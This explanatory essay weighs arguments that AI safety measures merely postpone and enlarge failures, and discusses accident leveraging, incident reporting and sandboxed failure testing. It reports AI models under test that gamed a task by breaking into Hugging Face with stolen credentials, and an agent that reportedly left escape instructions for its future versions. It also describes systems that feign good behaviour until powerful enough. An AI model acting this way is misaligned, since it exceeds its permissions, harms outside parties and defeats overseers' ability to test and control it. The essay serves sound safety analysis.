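Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can prevent disaster indefinitely, for three reasons. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safety measure relies on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or an off switch. The second, the perfection barrier, is that each gain in reliability is harder than the last, whereas doing damage takes no precision. The third, equilibrium fluctuation, is that even if AI helps to make AI safer, the dangers will sometimes outgrow the safeguards for a while, and one such period may be enough for a disaster.

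These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a catastrophic one certain. Developers can combine fallible checks. Three checks that each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their misses were unrelated. In practice, though, a failure that gets past one check is more likely to get past the next.

Two of the three philosophers have also worked with much lower probabilities. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), describes four ways humanity could survive. Extremely powerful AI might be too hard to build, governments might ban it, its goals might not require destroying people, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of these has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. It rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance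 of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. These figures don't contradict the premise, because a failure that kills 10,000 people is much more likely than one that destroys humanity. But the extreme failures make a late failure so much worse than an early one, so the argument works only if they are likely too.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that *AI Survival Stories* does not show that very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. In a published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they never claimed to prove that attempts to give AI safe goals will fail, only that success is less likely than optimists think, which is a reasonable view of the risk.

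### Nets and handles

Another response is to accept that failures will happen and limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary precautions of this kind, but they think that in an extreme case these would fail because of the same three obstacles. They also warn that such measures could make the timing of failures more variable, which raises the average damage if damage grows at an increasing rate. For example, if damage equals the square of the year, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 averages 125. The mathematics is right, but they give no evidence that limiting damage usually affects timing in this way.

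Proponents of this argument concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because handles make a fall less likely and also let the climber slow it. Some AI safety measures seem more like handles than like chalk, which only makes a fall less likely. For example, limiting which computers an AI system can reach prevents some failures and makes others smaller.

### Does safety make AI more powerful?

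One premise of this argument has some support. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that safety techniques such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers have arguably been crucial to making AI useful and therefore commercially successful. That success helps pay for more powerful systems.

But developers might build those systems anyway. In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, one commenter observes that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising way to make AI safe. If so, safety measures lower the chance of failure without making AI much more powerful. Similarly, the levees in New Orleans did far less harm if people would have built the houses behind them anyway.

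Another commenter says the paper leaves out the main measure that safety advocates want, a pause or halt to development. Unlike chalk, a pause stops the climb, so the argument gives no reason to oppose one and may even support it. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

### What happens after the first failure

The argument compares only first failures, which can be misleading. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly but lowers total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They reply that, unlike the later attacks, later AI catastrophes are not certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

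If this reply is right, the case against safety measures depends on how people react to early failures. An early failure is better than a late one only if it changes what happens next. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but a company whose AI system fails may repair it and carry on. In that case, the early failure adds to the later ones instead of replacing them.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider whether a larger first failure would teach people more, as the record of rocket launches suggests. They reply, in their climbing analogy, that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This assumes that one climb has no effect on the next, which anyone who thinks people learn from failure would deny. They admit they have no decisive answer to the suggestion that a serious fall might end climbing for good when a mild one would not.

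### Small accidents as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* describes a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Losing the city might have led to a ban in time to prevent this.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore recommend "accident leveraging", or using accidents, when they occur, to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. They say this does not support causing accidents. They cite the end of airships after the Hindenburg disaster and the difficulty of building nuclear reactors after Three Mile Island as precedents. But they acknowledge that car accidents kill more than a million people a year and have not led to a ban on cars.

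Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would have the desired effect. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, while a very large one may come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so there might be no warning. They add that campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility afterwards. They would rather use anger over job losses to build support for a ban, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that labour unrest has usually only delayed automation.

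### How companies and governments have responded

An incident in July 2026 provided a partial test of this argument. AI models that OpenAI was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Lawfare, OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on a task. The models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used stolen credentials and carried out tens of thousands of actions before anyone noticed. Hugging Face detected the attack about five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

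The incident attracted attention. DW reports on an American bill for a "kill switch", and notes that an existing commitment by AI companies is voluntary and would not have stopped a model that was still in testing. According to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*, federal policy had also relied on voluntary cooperation. The American think tank CNAS (2026) called the incident a warning shot and urged the government to expand its capacity to evaluate AI risks. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, reports that this incident and others involving Anthropic's models left lawmakers unsure how to handle serious events that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. The bills and recommendations show that officials noticed the warning, but they will make people safer only if someone acts on them.

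Smaller warnings inside OpenAI had not prevented the break-in. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a letter that state attorneys general sent the company on 3 August, citing reports of several earlier "red flags". In one, an AI agent had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's infrastructure. Similarly, before the Challenger disaster, NASA had recorded O-ring damage without establishing its cause. The letter's examples may be a biased sample, however, because warnings that led OpenAI to fix a problem in time would be less likely to appear in it.

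In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify news reports of 9,705 incident entries. About 71% of the reports mentioned some response. Many responses were specific to the product or company involved, as when OpenAI added reminders to take breaks after criticism of how ChatGPT handled people in distress. Others were broader, such as the 2020 announcements by several technology companies that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to police. Denials and refusals to act made up only about 1% of the labels.

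News reports miss repairs that companies make privately, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not test whether any response worked. The data show that organisations often react to AI incidents in some way, but not that small accidents lead to precautions against large ones.

Containing an accident can also hide it. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who says that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those that stay within their own systems. A safety measure that keeps an incident inside the company could therefore prevent harm to outsiders but also leave them without a warning. This is another case of error absorption, and reporting is again a better remedy than letting the harm happen. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies define in advance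 which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. It models its proposal on existing rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research.

### Failing on purpose

Developers can also learn from failures without waiting for accidents. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety should be "antifragile", a word the writer Nassim Taleb coined for things that improve when exposed to shocks. They define it by the gap between how well an AI system could do and how well it does. In simplified form, if V* is the value of the best possible behaviour and V(t) is the value of the system's actual behaviour at time t, the average gap up to time T is

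R(T) = (1/T) × the sum of [V* − V(t)] from t = 1 to T

The system is antifragile if R(T) falls over time and fragile if it rises. If four successive versions have gaps of 10, 8, 6 and 4, the running average falls from 10 to 9, 8 and then 7, so the system counts as antifragile. But by this definition, a system that improved through ordinary debugging would count even if it had never been under stress. Developers would also have to estimate the gap, for example from simulations, because nobody knows the best possible behaviour in the real world.

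The practical proposal is more useful than the definition. Jin and Lee want developers to keep their ordinary safeguards and cause recoverable failures in simulations or sandboxes (computer environments isolated from real systems). A developer might give an AI agent fake passwords and a task easier to finish by misusing them. If the agent misuses them, the developer can look for the cause, change the system and test it again with a different opportunity for misuse. Outside testers can look for failures the developer has not imagined, and testing continues after release because users and attackers keep finding new failures.

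Testing of this kind can turn a harmful safety programme into a beneficial one. In the earlier example, safety measures with a 15% chance of failure have an expected loss of 15, compared with 10 without them. If tests costing 1 reduce that chance to 8%, the total falls to 9. The tests provide this information without the loss of 10 that an early accident would cause.

The tests must stay contained, however. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a test can escape, as prescribed fires sometimes do. Jin and Lee also acknowledge that attackers may adapt faster than developers can, and that catastrophic failures are too rare to provide much feedback. Testing would be least useful against the kind of system that Sterri and Skjelbred describe, which would pass every test until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to pass.
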